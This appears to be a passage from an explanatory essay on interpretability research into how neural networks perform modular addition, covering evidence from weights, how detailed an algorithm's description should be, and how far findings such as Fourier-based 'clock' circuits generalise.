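Evidence from weights can rule out an algorithm even if it gives the same answers as the network. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied can't be relying on a table of memorised sums, because it does better when restricted to five frequencies. Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention can't be using a pure clock, because its scores depend on the difference between the inputs. In both cases, the researchers could have obtained the opposite result.

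The weights don't determine how detailed a description of a network's algorithm should be. Researchers who agree about every weight in two networks can still disagree about whether a slightly different way of multiplying makes a different algorithm. Unlike the rival readings of the XOR circuit, these descriptions needn't conflict, since one can leave out details that another includes. The right level of detail then depends on which of the network's behaviours someone wants to predict.

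It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a network that generates images of the answers uses the same trigonometric identities. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later work.
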